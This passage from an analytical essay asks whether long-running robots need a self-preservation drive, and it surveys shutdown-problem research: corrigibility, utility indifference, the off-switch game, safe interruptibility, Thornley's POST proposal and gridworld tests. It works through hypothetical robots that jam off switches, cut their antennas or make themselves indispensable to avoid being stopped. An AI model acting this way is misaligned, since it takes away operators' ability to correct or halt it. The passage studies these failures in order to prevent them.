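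The constitutive view suggests one better argument for the claim about long-lived robots. An ordinary regulator protects particular quantities, such as a battery's temperature, but nothing protects the regulator. A cell replaces its regulators along with everything else, and Froese and Ziemke expect that this ability would make a self-producing machine more robust than an ordinary one. So it seems right that a robot must eventually make its own parts if it has to last indefinitely and nobody ever brings it spares. But the argument implies only that a robot without this ability will wear out, not that it will start wanting to survive. A mission of ten or twenty years may also need only parts that last that long.

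### Do agents have to preserve themselves?

Many organisms act against their own survival. A honeybee usually dies from stinging a mammal, and Pacific salmon die after swimming upstream to spawn. If agency consisted of doing whatever keeps the agent going, a bee would stop being an agent when it took an action as decisive as stinging.

Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that their definition applies to how a system is organised, and does not require every act to prolong its life. The bee fed and regulated itself for weeks before it stung. This answer defends the definition, but weakens any inference that an agent meeting it would resist shutdown. The norm behind the sting comes from the defence of the colony, so even a creature that produces itself can have aims that outrank its survival. An artificial agent that met all three conditions might likewise let its operator shut it down.

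Those who accept autopoiesis also disagree about whether the language of purpose and agency, which scientists usually avoid when they describe nature, suits living things any better. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach of Di Paolo, Froese and Ziemke with Maturana's autopoietic approach on this question. Maturana and Varela originally held that it does not. In their account, the parts of a cell produce one another, and an observer adds the talk of purpose. On that view, a machine would not have a motive just because it rebuilt itself from scrap.

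Functionalists object that having a mind depends on what a system's states do, regardless of what the system is made of or who made it. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, whose argument Froese and Ziemke discuss, imagine a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. They call the robot cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it moving and on the table. The robot does not produce itself, so in their view cognition does not require self-production. They also describe a simple chemical system that produces itself but cannot meaningfully be said to sense or act.

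Froese and Ziemke reply that the limits are arbitrary. If the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though the crossing doesn't matter to it. They similarly argue that labelling a robot's inputs "hunger" and "thirst" doesn't make it want to eat or drink.

This reply works well against a definition that accepts any limit an observer imposes. It is weaker against a functionalist who asks for more, such as that the robot remembers near-falls, plans around the table's edges and gives up other things to stay on the table. Those limits would organise the robot's behaviour whoever had set them, just as fear of heights shapes people's behaviour even though they did not choose it.

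The two sides disagree less about shutdown than it seems. If the functionalists are right, a robot can be an agent without producing itself, so being an agent does not automatically give it a stake in its body. If Froese and Ziemke are right, a robot that does not produce itself has no concerns of its own, but it can still block a doorway while pursuing goals that somebody gave it. The robot dog that interfered with its shutdown is an example. Knowing that such a robot's purposes are not really its own does little to help an operator stop it.

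Bodies are not the only things that can maintain themselves. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) treats agency as organised autonomy in systems ranging from protocells to people, and includes sensorimotor autonomy as well as basic autonomy. Sensorimotor autonomy means, roughly, that a pattern of sensing and acting can keep itself going, as a habit does when each repetition makes the next more likely. A robot that learns continually could plausibly develop such habits without any metabolism. But a habit that sustains itself is not a drive to sustain the machine, and can even harm it, as smoking harms the smoker.

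### From having a body to resisting decay

Christov-Moore and colleagues try to connect the situation of living bodies directly to robots. Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent is part of the world it acts on.
2. It drifts towards terminal states.
3. It must therefore resist the drift.
4. To do so, it needs a homeostatic drive.
5. To keep this up over a long time, it seeks empowerment, roughly the ability to influence what happens next.

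They express the first step with Heidegger's phrase "being-in-the-world". The world can plainly change how a robot senses, chooses and acts, because its camera can get dirty, its arm can bend and its computer can overheat. They call this sensitivity. A chess program lacks it, because nothing that happens on the board can affect the program's ability to see the board. Sensitivity comes in degrees, and even a simulated agent can have some, for instance if it must find a certain resource to keep its eyesight sharp.

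The drift comes from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe never decreases. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. A terminal state is infinitely irreversible for the agent. They call an agent that faces such states mortal, and say it keeps its integrity as long as it avoids them. This step is also true, although the drift's speed varies enormously. A switched-off robot in a dry cupboard may drift very little in a year.

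The third step shifts the argument from anything with a body in the physical world to agents that regenerate themselves. Christov-Moore and colleagues write that the fundamental drive of an embodied agent is to persist, and they find the biological basis for this in the "autopoietic" drive of living systems to regenerate themselves. They then say that an autopoietic agent "will be forced to act" to make a loss of integrity less likely. A delivery robot has a body but is not autopoietic, so this claim need not hold for it.

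Decay does not make a thing resist decay. Beaulieu and Kriegman point out that whirlpools, soufflés and vulcanised rubber all deteriorate, but this does not make them alive. Giving a computer electricity only when it did something we liked would not teach it to work for electricity, because nothing in its organisation is set up to seek it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that the conditions of embodiment may "select for" agents that preserve their options. Natural selection may explain why organisms resist decay, but a single robot has no descendants, so natural selection cannot shape it, however long it runs. Buyers do select among robot designs, and they like machines that last. They presumably also like machines that stop when told to, so it is hard to predict what this kind of selection would favour.

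### Robots that somebody else keeps going

The third step can be weakened to the claim that something must counteract the drift if the robot is to last. That claim is true, but something other than the robot could do this. For example, a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might be kept in service in four ways.

Suppose first that a technician repairs the robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent's terminal states as those in which, according to the agent's own model of the world, it cannot continue and no outside reset will rescue it. A flat battery is not such a state if the technician always comes and the robot's model includes the technician. If the model leaves the technician out, the robot would be resisting its own collapse because it doesn't know about the technician.

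The hospital may instead replace broken robots with new ones. It can then keep the delivery service going for decades without any robot having a reason to avoid being scrapped.

It is unclear what a self-maintenance drive would protect in a robot that can be restored from backup. If the hospital saves the robot's software every night and loads it into a new body after an accident, the robot loses at most a day's learning. A drive to preserve the software would make the backup more important than the battery. Christov-Moore and colleagues count the sensors and actuators as part of the agent, so on their view the restored machine may not be the same agent. Cells can't be restored from backup, so biology offers no evidence about whether a robot's drive would protect only its software or its body as well.

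People usually do the maintenance, such as wiping the lenses, changing the tyres and plugging in the charger. Beaulieu and Kriegman regard this as normal for today's machines, whose bodies humans form, adapt and maintain. Resisting decay takes energy, but that energy can come from the people who maintain the machine.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly answer that a hospital is too easy a test case. They also have in mind disaster response and space missions, where nobody may be nearby to clean a lens. An isolated robot has to do some of its own upkeep, so the modest form of the third step holds for it.

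The fourth step still does not follow. An isolated robot can resist the drift with maintenance functions or maintenance subgoals, neither of which is a standing motive. The best argument for a drive is that an open-ended environment produces threats that no designer has listed, and a general motive to stay within safe limits covers more of them than a list of rules. This is sensible engineering advice, but a robot that plans for its task can also deal with unlisted threats. If it understands that a falling shelf would stop it from delivering medicines, it will avoid an unstable shelf even though no rule mentions shelves. A drive would make a difference mainly when the robot has no task or its task does not give it enough reason to protect itself.

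López-Díaz and Gershenson's paper, from June 2026, weakens the argument at the same point. They separate four properties that writers on agency often run together:

- **Autonomy**, in which a system regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible.
- **Goal-directedness**, in which it tends to maintain whatever keeps it viable.
- **Agency**, in which it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
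- **Open-endedness**, in which it can remake the very standards and abilities that define its future survival.

They describe the relations among these as partial and open to exceptions, with no single sequence that every system follows. They also argue that persistence is too weak a test of agency, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. So even if an isolated robot must stay within certain limits, we cannot infer that it regenerates itself or looks ahead. Nor does working in an open-ended environment make a robot open-ended in their sense, because it may meet many surprises on Mars while its designers' standards for success stay the same.

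Their approach also suggests a test for whether a robot produces itself. An experimenter could disable a part and check whether the rest of the machine rebuilds it, and whether the rest breaks down if the part isn't rebuilt. Long uninterrupted operation would not show either.

### Empowerment

The last step takes the robot from staying within limits to wanting influence. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. In its usual mathematical form, the empowerment of a state s is

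E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action or series of actions the agent takes from s, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions. If each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition also includes how accurately the agent can predict the results of its actions.

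If a robot on a large tiled floor can move one tile north, south, east or west, it can reach four different tiles in one move, so its empowerment over one move is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With a flat battery, it stays where it is whatever it tries, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Every terminal state has zero empowerment for the same reason.

Suppose the robot has enough charge for two moves, and the charger is two tiles to the north and refills the battery instantly. If the robot looks only one move ahead from each tile it could go to next, all four tiles score 2 bits, because each leaves it with one more move. It may well go south and strand itself. If it looks two moves ahead, the tile to the north scores highest. From there it could end up in seven different places, three where it would be stranded and four that it could reach by way of the charger. That is about 2.8 bits, compared with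 2 for the other tiles. The robot therefore heads for the charger, although nobody gave it the goal of keeping its battery charged.

This result shows why Christov-Moore and colleagues connect empowerment with survival over long periods, and why they stress the time horizon. The physical world drains the robot's battery, but the robot seeks the charger because its designer made empowerment its objective. With a different objective, such as staying within three tiles of a fixed sensor, it might never visit the charger.

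Persistence also does not always favour keeping one's options open. A young barnacle swims until it finds a suitable place, then cements itself there for life. Barnacles have thrived despite giving up nearly all their freedom of movement. A weather station bolted to a mountain may outlast a mobile robot that could fall off a cliff. Christov-Moore and colleagues call empowerment "one proposed approach" to maintaining homeostasis and mention other objectives that might work. This is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that homeostatic drives necessitate empowerment.

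A robot that maximised empowerment would have a full self-maintenance drive, because the objective would still apply after a delivery was done. The objective might also conflict with the robot's work. For example, handing over a parcel reduces what the robot can do with it.

### Their answer to the shutdown problem

A robot loses all its influence while it is switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that such a robot might resist shutdown, but they reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than vulnerable ones. They add that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share some of our priorities.

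The comparison of dangers might be right, but that doesn't make the vulnerable robot any easier to stop. The comparison also leaves out robots that are neither powerful nor self-preserving, as most robots built so far are.

The appeal to shared priorities rests on their argument that when agents depend on one another, each gains by protecting the others' ability to act, so self-preservation can grow into care. They accept that agents may instead compete for control, but think this often backfires in the long run because cooperation opens up more possibilities for everyone. This could give a robot good reason to keep its human partners healthy, but much less reason to let one of them switch it off. A simulation they cite is also discouraging, because agents helped a partner only when its needs formed part of their own drive, not when they could merely observe those needs.

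The priorities of a mortal robot and its operator are also likely to conflict over shutdown. Humans are vulnerable, mortal and dependent on one another, and they do not generally agree to die because a colleague thinks it would be best.

Another of their safety arguments works against them here. They expect a mortal agent to learn to be cautious about anything irreversible, and so to turn down large rewards that risk permanent harm. That caution would be welcome in most situations, but on their account, nothing is more irreversible for an agent than a terminal state. A robot that expected no restart would see being switched off as leading to a terminal state, so it would be most cautious when its operator tried to switch it off.

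## Whether a robot can keep itself working and still accept being switched off

Whether a robot that avoids a flat battery also avoids being switched off depends on how it compares its plans. It might avoid both, since either would end its work.

The warehouse robot from the earlier calculation has 100 time slots, and it completes 84 inspection rounds if it charges whenever its battery runs out. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an operator will switch it off for good after slot 50, when it has completed 42 rounds. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected total is (42 + 84)/2 = 63 rounds. If it jams the switch, it completes 84. A planner that counts only expected rounds would give up as many as 21 rounds to jam the switch.

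The robot would give up more rounds to jam the switch if the job were longer. With 1,000 slots and an even chance of a stop at slot 500, it would have completed 418 rounds by the stop and 834 by the end, so jamming the switch would be worth up to 208 rounds, half the difference.

The next comparison is only between plans that end at the same time. In this example, jamming the switch takes five rounds and cuts the chance that the robot is switched off to 1 in 100.

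| Plan | Rounds if it ends at slot 50 | Rounds if it ends at slot 100 | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charge, leave the switch alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Charge, leave the switch alone | 42 | 84 | 63 |
| Charge, jam the switch | 37 | 79 | 78.6 |

A robot that chooses its actions using the last column jams the off switch, while one that uses either of the middle columns charges and leaves the switch alone. This is because charging increases the work the robot does in both short and long runs, while jamming the switch only makes a long run more likely.

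So a robot can have a subgoal of maintaining itself without resisting shutdown, although one that simply maximises expected rounds will do both. The hard part is building a machine that compares plans in the other way, or that accepts being switched off for some other reason.

### A robot that looks after its own off switch

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a kind of machine that they called corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or assists correction from outside. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their four conditions, which are roughly these:

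- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The condition about repairs requires a kind of self-maintenance. If a robot works alone for two years, the radio receiver for its stop command may fail before the robot does. To be corrigible, the robot would have to maintain that receiver as well as its battery, not just be indifferent to being switched off.

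Utility indifference, the earliest method proposed, gives the agent a compensating reward when someone shuts it down. For the warehouse robot, the reward for a stop at slot 50 would be worth 42 rounds, so the robot would score 84 whether or not it jammed the switch. The method's weakness is that the robot would also gain nothing by mending the switch. Carey and Everitt note that such agents need not preserve equipment that they use only during shutdown, and need not avoid creating other agents that resist correction.

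A later method, causal indifference, scores each plan as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for an instruction to continue or to stop, so it would keep its brakes working in case it had to stop safely. It still has no reason to make sure that the operator is well informed. As of 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no method that led a system to accept correction in all the plausible simple examples.

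Their own definition, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent always shuts down when the human asks. It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks it to shut down whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. It is also cautious, meaning that if it shut down, people would on average be no worse off than under a neutral baseline. They prove that an agent with all three properties does people no harm on average. Without caution, an obedient agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a robot that props up a sagging shelf with its arm is hard to switch off even if it doesn't resist, because the shelf could fall.

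Carey and Everitt admit that their definition requires vigilance, meaning constant supervision, which a robot built to work unattended for months does not get. They also define an alternative in which the agent shuts down whenever it needs to, without waiting to be asked, but the agent must then work out for itself when shutting down would be better for people.

### Deferring to a better-informed operator

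In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot has a reason to value its off switch. The robot tries to do what a human wants but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the warehouse robot estimates a 60% chance that its next round will do the operator 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it will do 10 units of harm, perhaps by spreading spilled oil along the aisles. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for an operator who can always tell which rounds will do good, she allows those and stops the harmful ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better with a working off switch than without one. It will also keep its battery charged if it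 expects her to want more rounds later.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the operator makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong instruction a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should go ahead without her once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if her error rate is lower than the chance it assigns to its plan being harmful. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would defer only to an operator who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

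Carey and Everitt report earlier findings that agents of this sort may ignore a human who is not fully rational, and may ignore instructions if they started with inaccurate beliefs. The second failure is more worrying, because people most need to stop a robot when it has got something badly wrong.

Long operation could weaken a robot's reasons to accept being switched off. A robot that has watched the same operator for three years may have little left to learn from her, and so little reason to wait for her decision. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it.

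### A robot that people carry in from the rain

A robot can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The designers want it to go out because the outdoor job matters more. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside, which earns it no reward. The average reward for going out falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

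The interruptions have changed what the robot learned to do, even though it has not resisted anyone. Orseau and Armstrong warn that a learning agent might go further and disable the button people use to interrupt it. They call an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

Some common learning methods already have this property. In Q-learning, the agent values an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available afterwards, even if the agent then does something else. If a person overrides the robot in the rain, Q-learning still credits going outside with the value of carrying in a box. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions lower its estimate, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes it safely interruptible too. DeepMind (2017) tested this idea in a small simulated world,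 where an agent should cross a pink tile and risk interruption rather than learn to use a purple button to avoid being interrupted.

This approach can separate breakdown from shutdown. If the robot's battery goes flat outdoors, nobody has overridden its choice, so it still learns from the loss and can learn to charge in time. But the designers have to decide which events count as interruptions. If people carry the robot inside every time it rains, and it learns nothing from these rescues, it may never learn that rain is bad for it, which would be a problem if it later works where nobody can rescue it.

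### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, tries to state precisely why an agent is unlikely to leave its off switch alone. The agent can do nothing about a shutdown button, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem sets out the six assumptions behind the main theorem:

- The agent ranks two options the same way whatever else is available.
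- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. The warehouse robot prefers 84 rounds to 42, so it jams the switch.

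A designer could try to make the two outcomes exactly equal, as utility indifference does. But if someone then fits a slightly better battery that lets the robot complete 85 rounds by slot 100, with no change to its total at slot 50, the outcomes are no longer equal and the robot again has a reason to jam the switch. Thornley also finds that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button, which is a problem for anyone designing a robot to plan over years.

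### Indifference to the length of a run

The tie is easily broken only if the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that when it has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one makes it prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose the mint with chips over plain mint.

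In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have a kind of incomplete preferences called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Under POST, the warehouse robot would prefer 84 rounds to 10 if both trajectories end at slot 100. It would have no preference between 42 rounds ending at slot 50 and 84 rounds, or even 840, ending at slot 100. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

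Thornley argues that a robot that satisfies POST need not choose at random whether to jam its off switch, because a competent agent in the real world never treats the length of its run as certain. The operator may change her mind and the jam may fail, so the robot could be shut down early or keep running whichever option it picks. It is therefore choosing between two sets of odds over the same possible run lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one.

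Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them. If an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the assistant a dollar to bias the spin. A condition called Neutrality applies this to the length of a run, so the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Jamming the switch would lose the warehouse robot five rounds whichever length the run has, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

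Neutrality does not settle whether the robot should charge when charging is better if the robot is stopped at one time and worse if it is stopped at another. Suppose the charger is so far away that the robot must set off after eight rounds, and that the trip and the recharge take two slots. If the operator stops the robot at slot 10, charging means it will have completed eight rounds instead of the 10 it could have completed by running the battery flat. If she stops it at slot 50, charging means it will have completed 40 rounds instead of 10.

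Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for such cases. The agent adds up the utility of each plan over the possible lengths of time before shutdown, ignoring how its own actions affect the probability of each length. Setting off for the charger in time scores 8 + 40 = 48, and letting the battery run flat scores 10 + 10 = 20, so the robot charges. Designers can also weight the lengths so that the robot acts as if an early stop were rare, but it must not act as if it could change the probability of one.

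The case for accepting shutdown still depends on resistance taking effort or resources. If the robot happens to dock with its stop button against the wall, it blocks the button with no extra effort. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. Thornley also concedes that an agent might arrange in advance for another machine to keep it running if it receives good news, but expects this to take effort or resources and usually be easy to notice.

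A neutral agent can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn one dollar honestly or steal two. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and that shutdown would cost the agent's user a further 100 dollars. The agent steals anyway, because it gets an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. This is harder to do with a robot on the seabed than with a machine in an office.

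A neutral robot also would not repair its own off switch if the repair used up a round, because the repair would only make a short run more likely. Thornley aims to make agents accept shutdown, but does not try to meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions. A designer who wanted the robot to repair its switch could make that part of the job, for instance by rewarding the robot for every slot in which the switch works. Rewarding each repair would be a mistake, because the robot could earn more by breaking the switch first.

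### Does a flat battery count as being switched off?

If a flat battery counts as the end of a trajectory, the robot's indifference also applies to charging. Suppose, leaving the operator aside for now, that the charging contacts are corroded and the first recharge has an even chance of failing and stranding the robot after 10 rounds. The robot can almost eliminate this risk by giving up one round to clean the contacts. It would then complete nine rounds instead of 10 if the run ends when the battery first goes flat, and 83 instead of 84 if the run lasts to slot 100. Cleaning therefore loses one round at either length in return for a better chance of the longer run. Jamming the switch involves the same trade-off, and a neutral robot would leave the contacts dirty.

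Thornley discusses this problem using the example of a robot that might be hit by a car. The solution is to define shutdown as receiving a specific signal to shut down, so a crash does not count as a shutdown. Two trajectories in which the signal never arrives therefore have the same length, even if the robot breaks down early in one of them.

In the example, a litter-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once or wait for a gap in the traffic. Crossing at once gives it an even chance of completing four units of work or none, for an average of two. If it waits, it loses one unit but is certain to complete the other three. The shutdown signal will come at the same time in either case, so the robot compares only the expected work and waits.

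A robot that is neutral under this definition also cleans its contacts. If no stop signal comes before slot 100, the warehouse robot completes an average of (84 + 10)/2 = 47 rounds with dirty contacts and about 83 with clean ones. If the signal comes at slot 50, the averages are 26 and about 41. Cleaning leads to more rounds in both cases, so a neutral robot looks after its battery but still has no reason to give up anything to avoid the stop signal.

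For a real robot, "receipt" needs a careful definition. If a flat battery also cuts power to the radio, the robot never receives the signal, and the length of its trajectory depends on its battery again. Treating the signal as received when the operator sends it would be worse. A robot that cut its own antenna at slot 49 and worked until slot 100 would have the same trajectory length as one that stopped at slot 50, but could complete up to 42 more rounds, so it would prefer to cut the antenna. A receiver with its own small power supply would avoid both problems, provided that the signal actually stops the motors.

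### Tests in small simulated worlds

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to choose at random between runs of different lengths. The agents moved around small grids of squares, called gridworlds, and collected coins of different values. Each run ended after a set number of steps unless the agent moved onto a button that delayed the shutdown.

In one example, a run lasts two steps, or three if the agent presses the button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a two-step run and 4 in a three-step run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. The researchers wanted an agent that presses it half the time and collects the best available coin in either case.

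Each agent played the same gridworld 32 times in a row, and the more often it had already chosen a run length, the less reward it earned for choosing that length again. The agent could not remember its earlier choices, so it could not alternate between lengths, and the best it could do was choose at random.

The researchers scored the agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

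Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / M(l)

Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l, E(C | L = l) is the average value of the coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and M(l) is the highest average any agent could achieve in those runs. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 0 for neutrality if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

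After 100 million steps of training, the researchers tested the agents in gridworlds they had not seen. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the neutral agents were more useful, since the ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds. They suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from fitting those gridworlds too closely.

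These results show that agents can learn to make the random choice in the gridworlds and still make it in new layouts. They are only indirect evidence about shutdown resistance, because nobody orders an agent to stop, and an agent that behaves as intended still presses the delay button about half the time. The inference that an agent that chooses randomly would accept shutdown depends on Thornley's argument. The gridworlds also contain no batteries, so they do not test whether an agent can learn to ignore a stop signal's timing while taking care to avoid a breakdown.

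A later write-up of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that two language models trained in a similar way became less likely to give something up to delay their shutdown. But one also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so would have improved its work however long it ran. If a robot became reluctant in the same way, it might neglect upkeep that was worth doing regardless of when it was switched off.

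### What changes when somebody asks

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it alone, but its preference changes when it is told to drop it, and it does. An artificial agent's preference might also change, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes would see ignoring a request as worse than carrying on without one. Such an agent would not meet the assumption that it is indifferent to tampering with the button.

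This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every capable agent. But the agent has to care enough about requests to obey them, and on a longer job it may have to care more. Suppose the operator asks the warehouse robot to stop at slot 50. The robot completes 42 rounds if it obeys and 84 if it ignores her, so it obeys only if it treats ignoring a request as worse than losing 42 rounds. In the 1,000-slot job, with a request at slot 500, it would have to treat ignoring the request as worse than losing 416. A robot that reliably obeyed on short jobs might therefore disobey on a long one, even though its values hadn't changed.

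A designer could prevent a robot from resisting shutdown by giving requests to stop absolute priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which the robot can defer to the human, block its own shutdown or switch itself off. A non-Archimedean utility ranks one consideration so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first. A robot that ranked obedience above its task in this way would stop when asked, however long the task.

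Even that might not be enough if the robot cares only about requests it has received, because it could switch off its radio at slot 49 and never hear the request. If there is an even chance that the operator would have asked it to stop, switching off the radio is worth the same 21 rounds as jamming the switch. The robot must also care about people's ability to reach it, which is close to what Soares and colleagues required.

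Thornley agrees that designers should try to make agents that do what people want and that dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence in case both attempts fail, arguing that a simple condition is easier to train than a complex one. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall short of doing everything we want without being so indifferent to us that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad's example is again the dog, which sometimes disobeys but would not eat its owner. Thornley and Thorstad therefore disagree largely about how badly the first two defences are likely to fail, which cannot be determined from the theorem.

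### The price of indifference

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents do less work. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, the ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If the coin in the longer run were worth 400, the neutral agent would still take the short run half the time.

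Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you are jailed. The argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores its ability to extend its run.

Thornley had already answered a similar charge. In Joyce's example of such bad reasoning, a shady character asks you for 10 dollars to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose 10 dollars than have a smashed windscreen. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. The agent is therefore not irrational, but this does not help an owner who wanted the extra rounds.

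A better reply is that the coin-tossing happens mainly during training. Outside the laboratory, where the agent can't be certain how long it will run before being shut down, Thornley expects it to pursue its goals much like a person who was sure they could not affect their chance of dying. It would still invest in later work. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, and they plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

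A neutral robot would still lose some work. Suppose the warehouse closes at slot 50 unless the robot spends one round asking for an extension, which the operator would gladly grant. If the robot receives closing time as a stop signal, it won't spend that round, and it may lose 42 rounds that everyone wanted. The operator can avoid that loss by arranging the extension herself. She doesn't also have to remind the robot to charge, as long as it has learned in training that a flat battery is not a stop signal.

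## How Mars rovers look after themselves

If long operation in the physical world forces robots to develop a self-maintenance drive, Mars is a good place to look for one. Rovers work there for years in cold and dust, where nobody can replace a battery or free a wheel. Controllers can't steer them moment by moment either, because radio signals take 8 to 21 minutes each way (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*). If a rover began to slide down a slope, its controllers might learn of it 21 minutes later, and their order to stop would take another 21 minutes to arrive.

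NASA's solar-powered rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004 on missions meant to last 90 days. Spirit lasted until 2010 and Opportunity until 2018. Curiosity landed in August 2012 and Perseverance in February 2021. Both use plutonium generators and were still operating in November 2026. If a robot physically needed a self-maintenance drive to last this long, all four should have one. We can check this in the detailed accounts engineers have published of what the rovers did when things went wrong.

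### What the rover does and what people do

*The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (Reeves and Neilson, 2005) describes Spirit's routine on an ordinary sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than ours). Controllers sent the rover a list of activities at around 9:00 local time. Spirit carried them out, transmitted its data, and turned off its computer and most of its electronics at about 15:30 to save power. Engineers call this state sleep. Overnight, only a clock and the battery boards stayed on, except during short wake-ups for radio sessions with spacecraft orbiting Mars. In the morning, the computer came back on once the current from the solar panels reached 2 amps.

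A solar-powered rover that stays on all night drains its batteries, so shutting down often helps it survive. The arguments in earlier sections instead treat shutdown as a threat to survival. *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection* (Neilson, 2005) explains that the need to recharge by day to survive the night influenced the design of the rovers' fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detect problems and respond without waiting for people.

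Fault protection also has to deal with human error. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists solar heating, cold and radiation among the dangers to a spacecraft, and adds that commands and software updates from Earth can introduce mistakes.

If a problem is serious enough, the rover enters safe mode. It stops its planned work, maintains its power, heat and radio contact, and waits for instructions. It responds to lesser problems in more specific ways. The table gives examples from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity.

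| Trouble | What the rover does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The battery runs low | Cancels its scheduled radio sessions, sets up new ones at 11:00 and turns itself off | Reduce its workload until it has recharged |
| A program hangs | Restarts its computer, with delays that leave time for commands from Earth | Find the cause and send new instructions or software |
| A wheel slips too much | Stops, and does not move again if a later command tells it to drive | Study the data, clear the error and plan another drive |
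| No commands arrive for a long time | Checks its radio equipment and tries other ways to reach Earth | Keep calling and listening |

These are all maintenance functions. Engineers wrote each response in advance, so the rover does not have to work out that a flat battery would harm its mission.

### Spirit could not turn itself off

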